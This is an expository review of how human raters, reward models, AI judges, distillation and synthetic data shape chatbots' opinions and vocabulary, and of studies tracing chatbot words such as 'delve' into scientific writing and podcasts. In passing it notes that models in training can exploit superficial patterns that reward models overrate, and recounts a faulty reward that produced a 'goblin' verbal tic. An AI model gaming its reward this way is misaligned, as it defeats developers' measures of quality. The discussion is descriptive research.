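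To test this explanation, the researchers had a model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer always won, DPO raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answer always won, the model moved only partway toward opposition, because training on example answers had left it with little tendency to oppose immigration. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, changed its support by no more than 2 points in either case. The experiment shows that preference learning can change a model's opinions when the compared answers take opposing positions, but the effect depends on the algorithm, and no real group of raters would be so unanimous.

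This also helps explain why Ali and colleagues found an effect. Some of the answers in their study came from a model playing an empathetic person and others from one playing a believer in patriarchy, so the answers raters judged differed in values.

In Ryan and colleagues' work on varieties of English, too, example answers mattered more than preference learning. For stereotypes, pretraining seems to matter most. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models for how often each one preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. In one OLMo model, the preference rose most sharply during the first 7 percent of pretraining, and later stages, including DPO, changed it only slightly. Stereotypes differ from opinions, though, since a model can associate a group with laziness without recommending any policy.

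Developers can also teach a particular population's values deliberately. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, trained models on Singaporeans' answers to the World Values Survey. The models became 17.4 percent more accurate, on average, at predicting the answers of groups they had not seen in training, but the gaps in accuracy between groups widened. *LKValues* (2026) trained models on examples of Sri Lankan values and found large improvements in Qwen models, but not consistently in Aya Expanse models. Both studies used explicit statements of what people value, which are much clearer evidence of their values than a preference for one chatbot answer over another.

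### Surveys of finished models

Most research on chatbots' values gives finished models questionnaires designed for people. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. According to the summary in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the models disproportionately reflected the views of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Many of the raters we know about were also well educated. But educated people probably wrote much of the pretraining text too, so the match doesn't show whether the raters or the text were responsible.

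Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found a similar lean in a different task. They asked models to write statements on behalf of a described person, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Llama 2's chat models, which had learned from human ratings, followed these descriptions more reliably than models trained only on example answers. The difference was greatest for opinions common among liberals and women. But the chat models had also learned from different example answers, so the raters may not have been the cause.

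Liu and colleagues also found that a model's answers to survey questions barely predicted which side of an issue it was better at writing for. A model that chose one side in a multiple-choice question was better at writing in support of that side only 51.5 percent of the time. A questionnaire can therefore mislead people about how a chatbot will treat the same issue in conversation.

#### The cultural map

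The most widely cited comparison between countries uses a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from international surveys. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, and its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on this map and found that they clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

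Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. They asked ten questions on subjects including God, abortion, homosexuality, trust and national pride. Two models refused too many of the questions to be given a position. The table shows seven of the other ten models. Higher numbers mean more self-expressive or more secular.

| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular values |
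|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models were on the self-expressive side of the map, wherever their developers were based. They varied much more on the other axis, where four were on the traditional side. The models were therefore more spread out than a cluster near a few Western countries would be. Their shared lean towards self-expression matches what Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in their five-country survey.

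The exact positions are unreliable. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question in 30 different wordings and repeated one wording ten times. In 42 percent of cases, one model's answers to a question varied more than the models' average answers differed from one another. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

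This variation makes it hard to say that one model is more Western than another. It casts less doubt on the finding that all the models lean Western, because random variation would scatter them in both directions. But a flaw shared by all the tests could still produce that result. Every question was in English, and the models were instructed to answer as human beings, so they may have been imitating the typical English-speaking survey respondent. Nguyen and Ahmad themselves interpret the Western lean as reflecting this kind of questionnaire more than the training data.

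*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages across 14 topics and found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. The size and direction of the shift varied by topic, so no language had a consistent political lean. A single pool of raters with a shared outlook would not easily produce this pattern. Differences in the text available in each language might produce it, but so might different raters for each language, if a company used them.

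### Raters' countries and models' answers

Many of the raters whose countries are known lived in the Philippines, Bangladesh or Africa. If raters passed their countries' values on to models, models' survey answers should somewhat resemble answers from those places. Instead, researchers have found that they resemble answers from English-speaking and Protestant European countries, or at least put a similar emphasis on self-expression. This counts against the idea that a chatbot simply takes on the values of the countries where its raters live, and fits the evidence that pretraining and example answers have more influence on opinions.

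A finished model's position on the map is weaker evidence about whether raters have any influence at all. Suppose a base model starts at 4 on the self-expression axis, and its raters' countries average −1. If the ratings pull the model a tenth of the way towards them, it ends at 3.5. It would still look thoroughly Western, even though its raters had moved it. Tao and colleagues, like Nguyen and Ahmad, placed finished models on the map, but detecting such a pull requires surveying the same model before and after preference learning.

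Raters also had little opportunity to express national values. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly for agreement with its researchers and gave them written criteria. A Filipino rater with traditional views on divorce might well have chosen the answer OpenAI would prefer, because the job was to apply the company's criteria. Those choices would then train the model on the company's values. Most comparisons would have had nothing to do with divorce, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models seldom produce a traditional answer for raters to choose.

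Even raters who followed their own judgement would not represent their countries. The raters were mostly graduates who worked online in English. A graduate in Dhaka who does freelance work for American companies may answer a values survey differently from the average Bangladeshi. National averages are therefore a poor guide to what these raters believed.

Finally, the raters whose nationalities are known may not be the ones who rated the surveyed models. The nationalities come from a small survey of InstructGPT's raters. For most of the models on the cultural map, nobody outside the companies knows whether there was a mismatch to explain. The Chinese models don't settle the question either, because their position on the self-expressive side suggests a shared cause other than nationality, such as English pretraining text, example answers copied from American chatbots, or the English questionnaire.

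Community Alignment could support a better test, because it recorded ratings from five countries on answers written to express different values. Researchers could train a separate copy of a model on each country's ratings, using the same prompts and number of choices. They could give every copy the same values survey before and after training, in several languages and wordings, and also ask it for ordinary advice. If the copy trained on Indian ratings moved towards Indian survey answers and the French copy towards French ones, raters' national values would have carried over, even if both copies still looked Western on the map.

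## When models do the rating

Developers now use language models to make some of the comparisons that they once paid people to make. Human raters' habits can still reach new models, because the judging model may have learned from human choices, and new models learn from the writing of older ones. Judging models also add their own preferences. Anthropic and Google still use human ratings, but their public descriptions don't show what share of the comparisons people make.

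### How AI feedback works

The best-known method is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which relies on a set of written principles called a constitution. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against the principles and rewrites it. It might check, for example, whether the answer is honest or helps with something harmful. The model can repeat these steps several times, and developers then train it on the final versions. In the second phase, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate model picks the one that fits the principles better.

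The resulting record contains a prompt, two answers and a choice, just like a human rater's, and developers can train on it in the same ways. A judge asked to choose the more honest of the two answers about the pumpkin might pick the hedged one because it admits uncertainty, or the direct one because there is no serious doubt about what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. Either way, the judge is choosing the whole answer, including whether it uses contractions.

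Models can also score answers one at a time. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a system that combines three kinds of reward. Fixed rules cover whatever a program can check. Reward models that give a single score are consistent, but the model being trained can learn to exploit superficial patterns they overrate. Language models that act as judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

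### How much human rating remains

The clearest recent statement, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports that the company uses workers from outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data as part of the training text. It adds that the company may train on chats that users report through feedback buttons and on data from employees' use of internal models. Neither document gives the number of raters, their countries or their share of the comparisons.

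Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training material, and Google says the same of its open model Gemma 4. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed", partly because Google introduced them with "for example", so the list may be incomplete.

OpenAI's practice is harder to determine. The *GPT-5.6* system card mentions information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could mean ratings, example answers or both. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data that vendors and experienced professionals created, but doesn't mention preference ratings. This doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped using them, because the summary follows a European Union form that has no question about raters. The form covers public datasets, licensed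 data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, meaning data that models generate.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, designs reward models for each, and then combines the specialists into one model. Kili Technology, a company that supplies training data, reports that DeepSeek also uses a language model as a judge for tasks that are hard to check, which reduces its dependence on large-scale human annotation. NVIDIA lists the collection and labelling of the combined model's training data as "Undisclosed".

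The EU has enforced its requirement to publish training summaries since August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, gave the Swiss open model Apertus an A for transparency, GPT-6 Astra a C+, Claude Opus 5 a C and DeepSeek-V4 a D+. But even a perfect summary could leave out who rated the answers, because the form has no question about raters.

### Tastes that pass through the judge

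A model used as a judge may have learned from human ratings during post-training, and could then apply the same tastes to millions of new answers. In MultiPref, for example, GPT-4 Turbo preferred long, structured and formal answers slightly more strongly than the human raters did. It could have learned this preference from raters' judgments in post-training, or acquired a taste for formal prose in pretraining.

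Human choices can also influence the judge's instructions. Some judges score answers against a rubric, or checklist, for the particular question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) presents a way to learn such checklists from human preferences, and discusses another system, P-GenRM, that turns people's preferences into scoring criteria. If the people who supplied the preferences tended to choose formal answers, formality could become a written criterion that a judge could apply without further human involvement.

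The best evidence that a judge's preferences affect the trained model comes from image tasks. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers that a model had given to questions about pictures. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three recent models then scored both versions and flagged answers that described things not in the picture.

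| Judge | Score, original | Score, added style | Answers flagged, original | Answers flagged, added style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61 | 58 |

All three increases in score are statistically significant, but the number of flagged answers fell by only one to three per judge. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since "there appears to be a dog" is arguably a smaller mistake than "there is a dog" when the picture contains no dog. The added openings don't make a claim more cautious, but the scores combine the effects of the openings and the cautious wording, so they don't show how much each contributed.

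The researchers next examined VLFeedback, a preference dataset for image tasks in which AI judges had rated answers from 12 models. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and 1.85 times as many uses of "appears to be". After DPO on these pairs, a model hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. AI feedback can therefore pass on a verbal habit and amplify it, as human ratings can. But the 1.48 ratio doesn't show why the judges preferred the hedged answers. If those answers were also longer, they would contain more hedges for that reason alone.

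This experiment doesn't show that the judges' preference for hedges came from human raters. Raters on LMArena and in PRISM preferred confident answers. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on text became 22.6 percent less accurate on average when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. Judges may favor hedges in image tasks because the usual mistake there is describing something that isn't in the picture. A judge's preferences can evidently depend on the task, and they may differ from those of the people whose ratings it learned from.

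### Reward models that respond to a model's style

Developers often build preference data from answers that several models wrote, so a reward model may learn to recognise and favour the way a particular model writes. Fein and colleagues looked for this by measuring how familiar each answer was to each of ten language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A model's surprise at an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. They then compared each model with the other nine:

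relative familiarity = median surprise of the other nine models − this model's surprise

If an answer's surprisal is 0.50 per byte under Llama and the median under the other models is 0.60, the answer's relative familiarity to Llama is 0.10. Plain, predictable text has low surprisal under every model, so the difference should reflect how much an answer resembles one model's writing in particular.

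The researchers calculated this for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and compared it with the scores from their five reward models. The average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model. It reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, positive in some cases and negative in others. Squared, these figures suggest that familiarity accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation in a reward model's rankings on average, and 4 to 16 percent with some language models.

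A preference this weak could still grow during training, for the same reason that a slight human preference can. But the correlation doesn't prove that the reward models favoured the style itself. If a model with a recognisable style also gives better answers, a good reward model will score answers like them higher. The researchers suspect that reward models learn these styles from public preference datasets, which contain many answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but they did not train reward models with and without those answers to test this. They also cite Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher than others.

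### Learning from another model's writing

Style passes most directly from one model to another through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In the version that the developers of *GLM-5* use as their last training stage, the student writes an answer and receives a reward for each token:

reward = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

Suppose the student has a 0.5 percent chance of writing "underscores" at some point in a sentence, while the teacher has a 2 percent chance. If the student writes the word, its reward is ln 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the word more likely. If the student's chance were 4 percent, the reward would be ln 0.5, or about −0.7, and training would make the word less likely. Training therefore moves the student towards the teacher's rate of use, whether or not anyone likes the word.

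GLM-5's teachers are copies of the same model from earlier training stages, and DeepSeek-V4's are its own specialist models. A habit that a teacher picked up from raters could reach the finished model without another rating. But the student has to write a word before it can be rewarded for it, so this method rarely introduces words the student never uses, whereas training directly on a teacher's answers can.

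Developers also use older models to write training data for newer ones. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, along with specialised internal and third-party models. Any preferences the older models learned from raters could pass to the new one, much as a small Llama model became more neutral after training on ChatGPT's conversations. But a list of sources doesn't show which habits the new model picked up.

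Chatbot prose can also reach new models less deliberately, through the web. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have published a great deal of it, and companies have continued to collect web pages for pretraining. OpenAI says the crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. Anthropic says its own crawler ran from March 2024 to July 2026, entirely after ChatGPT's release, though many of the pages it collected must be older. Neither company estimates how much of this text came from chatbots, and both filter what they collect.

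In PubMed abstracts, "delves" was nearly 70 times as common in early 2024 as in 2020. A base model that learns academic writing from the newer abstracts would start with a higher rate of the word. Preference learning multiplies that starting rate, so the word would end up more common than before even if raters were indifferent to it. Testing this would require pretraining one copy of a model on text from before 2022 and another on text from after 2022, then training both identically.

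### What written principles change

When a model judge follows written principles, the norms come first from the people who wrote them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave. Its credited authors include five named people and "several Claude models", so models helped to write the norms as well as apply them. In Coyne's terms, such a judge extends the designers' judgement, and the nationality of human raters should matter less for anything the document covers.

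But the document can't cover everything, and Anthropic doesn't want it to. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". The broader a principle is, the more the result depends on how the judge interprets it. Honesty, for instance, is no reason to prefer "it is" to "it's". If two answers are equally honest, the judge still has to choose one, and may do so by length, formality or familiar phrasing. Judges built on different base models may also interpret a principle differently, since some values carry over from pretraining.

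Principles can affect a model's style even when no answers are compared. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and answers as well as to rank possible answers. Anthropic also trains models on synthetic documents that express the constitution's ideas. Claude's own phrasing can therefore enter the next model along with the principles.

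It might help to make the judge's reasons explicit. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that the standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for a choice, but people find some reasons more plausible than others. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume it was for the small classes, not because Brown comes first in the alphabet. The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option, grouped these into 10 or 15 named factors, and trained a preference model on the factors alone. These factors predicted people's choices about moral dilemmas and films better than the same number of random factors did, and participants could improve the predictions by correcting the reasons the method had inferred.

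The method is less promising so far for chatbot answers. The factors captured only about 6 percent of the variation between answers, compared with 14 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines, and the experiments with participants didn't include chatbot answers. The language model also selects which reasons to consider, so its own standard for a good answer still affects the result.

### Two developers' accounts of verbal habits

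The best-documented case of a reward producing a verbal habit is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which OpenAI traced to the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" when using that personality, and the company's figures imply that "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy answer as in an ordinary one.

When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This fits OpenAI's account that the habit spread through reused answers, but the faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, since the model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. The instruction OpenAI added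 to Codex was not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and it appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the Nerdy reward, but its explanation doesn't depend on a workforce from a particular region. A chatbot can therefore acquire a distinctive vocabulary without one, though this doesn't show that "delve" spread the same way.

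*GLM-5* reports more generally that training only on model-written answers tends to produce recognisably "model-like" prose, often verbose and formulaic. To counter this, its developers added answers by human experts as examples of good style. They don't report how much this helped or who the experts were. If the method works, the choice of writers will matter again, because the model will learn from the experts' own sentences.

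## Has the style spread into human writing and speech?

Words that chatbots overuse have become much more common in published writing since ChatGPT's release, mostly because people now write with chatbots. People also seem to have started using some of these words in unscripted conversation, but that increase is smaller, and the use of "delve" has already fallen back to its earlier level.

### Pasted, edited or adopted

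A biologist's abstract may contain the word "delve" because a chatbot wrote the sentence, because a chatbot replaced the biologist's "examine" while correcting the grammar, or because the biologist wrote "delve" unaided after seeing it in many chatbot answers. Counting words can't show which of these happened, and only in the last case has the biologist's own language changed. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta raised this problem early, in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024). They pointed out that researchers whose abstracts resemble ChatGPT's prose may have picked up the habit while using ChatGPT for something else.

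Writers tend to keep chatbot text once it is in a document. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) found that writers later deleted 7.2 percent of the characters an AI tool had inserted, compared with 9.6 percent of those they had typed themselves. People can therefore put a lot of chatbot vocabulary into print by pasting and editing, even if their own vocabulary doesn't change.

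### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated how many abstracts had been run through a chatbot without having to identify which ones. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

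They recorded what share of PubMed abstracts contained each word in each year from 2010 to 2024, using 15.1 million abstracts in all. They then projected each word's share for 2024 from the last two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

The researchers expected a word that was already spreading to keep spreading at the same pace. If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they used its 2022 share unchanged.

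In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If chatbots caused the whole excess, writers must have used them on at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. The true figure should be higher, because chatbots don't add "potential" to every abstract they edit, and some of those abstracts would have contained the word anyway.

Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "across", gave 13.4. They averaged the two to get their published lower bound for 2024, 13.5 percent. The bound was about 5 percent for the United Kingdom and 20 percent for China and South Korea. The researchers note that native speakers may use chatbots just as often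 but be better at removing unnatural words.

Ordinary changes in science are unlikely to explain the excess. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. Several did during the Covid pandemic, but nearly all of them were related to the subject matter, such as "lockdown". In 2024, almost all the excess words were stylistic, and two-thirds of these were verbs.

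### Newer estimates

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of sentences that a model had substantially changed. The researchers measured word frequencies in papers from 2020 and in model-written text, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched each month's papers. By September 2024, the estimated share was 22.5 percent in computer science abstracts and 7.7 percent in mathematics abstracts. In tests on mixtures with a known share of model text, the error was below 3.5 percentage points.

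This approach depends on which model and prompts produce the comparison text. Two studies that used it on computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 18 and 35 percent, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Their own method avoids the problem by extending the excess-word approach. Let a be the share of papers that had a chatbot's help, h the share of unassisted papers that contain a given word, and m the share of assisted papers that contain it. Then

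observed share = (1 − a) × h + a × m

and therefore

a = (observed share − h) / (m − h)

The pre-ChatGPT trend gives h, the share of unassisted abstracts that contain a word. The share of assisted abstracts that contain it, m, is unknown but can't be more than 1, so the share of abstracts that are assisted, a, must be at least (observed share − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained "these", and the trend predicted 33 percent. The earlier method subtracts the predicted share from the observed share, which gives a lower bound of 17 percent. The new formula gives 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 percent. With a large enough group of words, nearly every assisted abstract contains at least one of them, so m is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share.

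| Study | Texts | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% of abstracts |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% of abstracts |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers |

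The last figure includes papers in which a chatbot edited only a paragraph or two. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections. Surveys make the high totals believable. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70 percent of respondents said they used AI to help with writing.

These estimates assume that people's own vocabulary has stayed on its earlier trend, and small errors in that assumption can change them substantially. In one calculation for all of 2025, 95 percent of papers contained at least one word from the group, while the trend predicted about 84 percent, which implies that 68 percent of papers had a chatbot's help. If people had adopted some of the words themselves, and 88 percent of unassisted papers now contained one, the estimated share of papers with a chatbot's help would fall to 58 percent.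 Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but expect changes in people's own vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. They add that some authors now avoid these words, which would make the estimate too low.

The rise also appears in news writing and in languages other than English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT-4.1 model continue news sentences in 34 languages, as Juzek and Ward had done with abstracts. He then counted the 20 words the model overused most in each language in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 percent more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5 percent less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. These counts also can't show whether journalists pasted, edited or adopted the words.

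### The fall of "delve"

By 2024, use of "delve" had risen by about 1,500 percent and "intricate" by about 700 percent across six scholarly databases, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026). Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in 1.29 million abstracts on the preprint site arXiv and found that use of "delve", "intricate" and several others began to fall around April 2024, just after researchers had publicised such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, while "is" and "are", which it tends to remove, kept falling.

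Geng and Trotta think writers still used chatbots but had begun to remove the notorious words. They think "significant" was left in because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Another research group attributed the fall in the notorious words to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for that.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studied 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Eleven of the 17 words it tracked were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021–2022, but by 2026 seven of those had fallen below their earlier level. The study favours a change in the models as the explanation for this decline. Some well-known words didn't decline, which it takes as a sign that authors weren't deliberately avoiding AI vocabulary. That inference is weak, since authors may know about "delve" and not about the other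 words.

Tests of the models suggest that both explanations are partly right. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had successive GPT models edit human-written abstracts. GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380, GPT-4-turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5 reduced them to 0.7 times the human level. Since GPT-4o still overused the word heavily, its release can't explain most of the fall in 2024, although a gradual move away from GPT-3.5 may have contributed. GPT-5 helps explain why the word has stayed rare since.

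The decline of a few famous words doesn't mean that chatbots influence writing less. The CHI papers' denser wording and wider vocabulary, which few authors would think to hide, showed no reversal in 2026.

### Unscripted speech

Speech is better evidence of adoption than writing because people can't paste text into a conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But speakers often write out their talks beforehand, possibly with a chatbot's help.

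Yakura and colleagues found a similar pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, then turned to podcasts to avoid scripted speech. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and trained a classifier to detect spontaneous speech from signs such as hesitations and repetitions. The classifier matched human judgements about 90 percent of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, totalling 737,083 hours of audio.

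To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they built what economists call a synthetic control, in four steps:

1. Measure the share of episodes that contain "delve" in each month.
2. Choose 100 other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and whose use followed a similar path in the six years before its release. Leave out the words closest in meaning, because people who switch to "delve" may say "explore" less.
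3. Find the weighted average of those words that best matches the use of "delve" before the release.
4. Follow that average after the release, and treat the gap between it and "delve" as ChatGPT's effect.

The table shows the gap 13 to 18 months after the release and in the last six months of data, which end in April 2026.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
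| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The science and technology result has a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 63 percent. When the researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 comparison words in place of "delve", none produced as large a departure. The education result narrowly misses statistical significance, and in sports podcasts "delve" was 7 percent below its control. The increase was largest among people who probably read the most chatbot prose. The later fall in speech also supports the view that people avoided the word once it became notorious, because no model was editing what they said.

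"Delve" could be a special case, so Yakura and colleagues applied the method to 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 grew faster than their controls after its release, 13 of them clearly. Eight grew more slowly, two of them clearly, including "underscore", which ChatGPT heavily overuses. On average, the 36 words gained about 7 percent a year relative to their controls over the first 18 months. The paper also reports a median peak about 50 percent above the control, but that figure uses only each word's highest point. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have kept their gains.

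#### A smaller study of conversation

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used a simpler design. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers per podcast from before and after 2022. They started with 34 words associated with chatbots, 20 of which occurred in the transcripts. As a baseline, they used 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve".

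They report that use of the 20 words increased by about 23 percent (an average log ratio of 0.210). The synonyms' average log ratio was 0.033, which is not significant. The first figure matches the published rates only if it compares raw counts, which would overstate the increase because the later transcripts contained about 6 percent more words. Adjusting for the difference in length lowers the increase to about 16 percent, which is still significant (z ≈ 2.6), and turns the synonyms' small rise into a small fall. The gap between the two groups doesn't change.

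Results for individual words are much less certain. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, close to the figure from the larger study, but it appeared only about 32 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards. Five words rose significantly, including "surpass", "boast" and "align", while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Align" may have risen partly because technology podcasts began to discuss AI alignment. "Underscore" didn't occur at all.

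Neither study measured whether the speakers used chatbots. A host may have used one to prepare questions, and a guest may have learned a word from AI-edited articles or from other people. Learning words from articles or other people would still spread the style, but it wouldn't show that talking to a chatbot changes how someone speaks.

### Were the words already rising?

Nearly all the overused words were becoming more common before ChatGPT existed, so later increases might have happened without it. This is a serious problem for Anderson and colleagues, who compared one period before 2022 with one after it. A steady rise across both periods would look the same as an effect of ChatGPT. The synonyms they used for comparison don't solve this, because those words may not have been rising in the same way.

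Yakura and colleagues have a better answer, since they chose comparison words whose use had changed in a similar way. They also repeated the analysis with 28 pretend release dates for ChatGPT, each at least 18 months before the real one. Use of the words that ChatGPT favours showed almost no acceleration after any of these dates. The acceleration appeared at the real release date and was greatest when the analysis started from September 2023, as one might expect if people picked up the words gradually.

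Written evidence also supports Juzek and Ward's suggestion that chatbots sped up an existing change. Kobak and colleagues allowed for two more years of growth before calculating the excess. In the ten languages for which Juzek had news going back to 2012, the rises after 2022 were larger than earlier shifts, though smaller than in scientific English. But the evidence doesn't rule out that ChatGPT favoured these words because people were already starting to like them.

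### Experiments with chatbots and writing suggestions

Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether people pick up a chatbot's words. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the alternative 17 percent.

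The participants then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures without the chatbot. They still used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can cause people to choose different words, at least for a few minutes. People adopt one another's words to a similar degree in conversation, so the effect isn't unique to AI. Choosing "mug" over "cup" is easier than taking up a formal word like "intricate". Participants also had a reason to keep the game's vocabulary, because they were describing pictures for another player of the same game.

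Writing suggestions affect text more directly, because the model's words go straight into it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o when they paused and could accept them with one key. The suggestions saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians, and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. Some of the Indians who had suggestions described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

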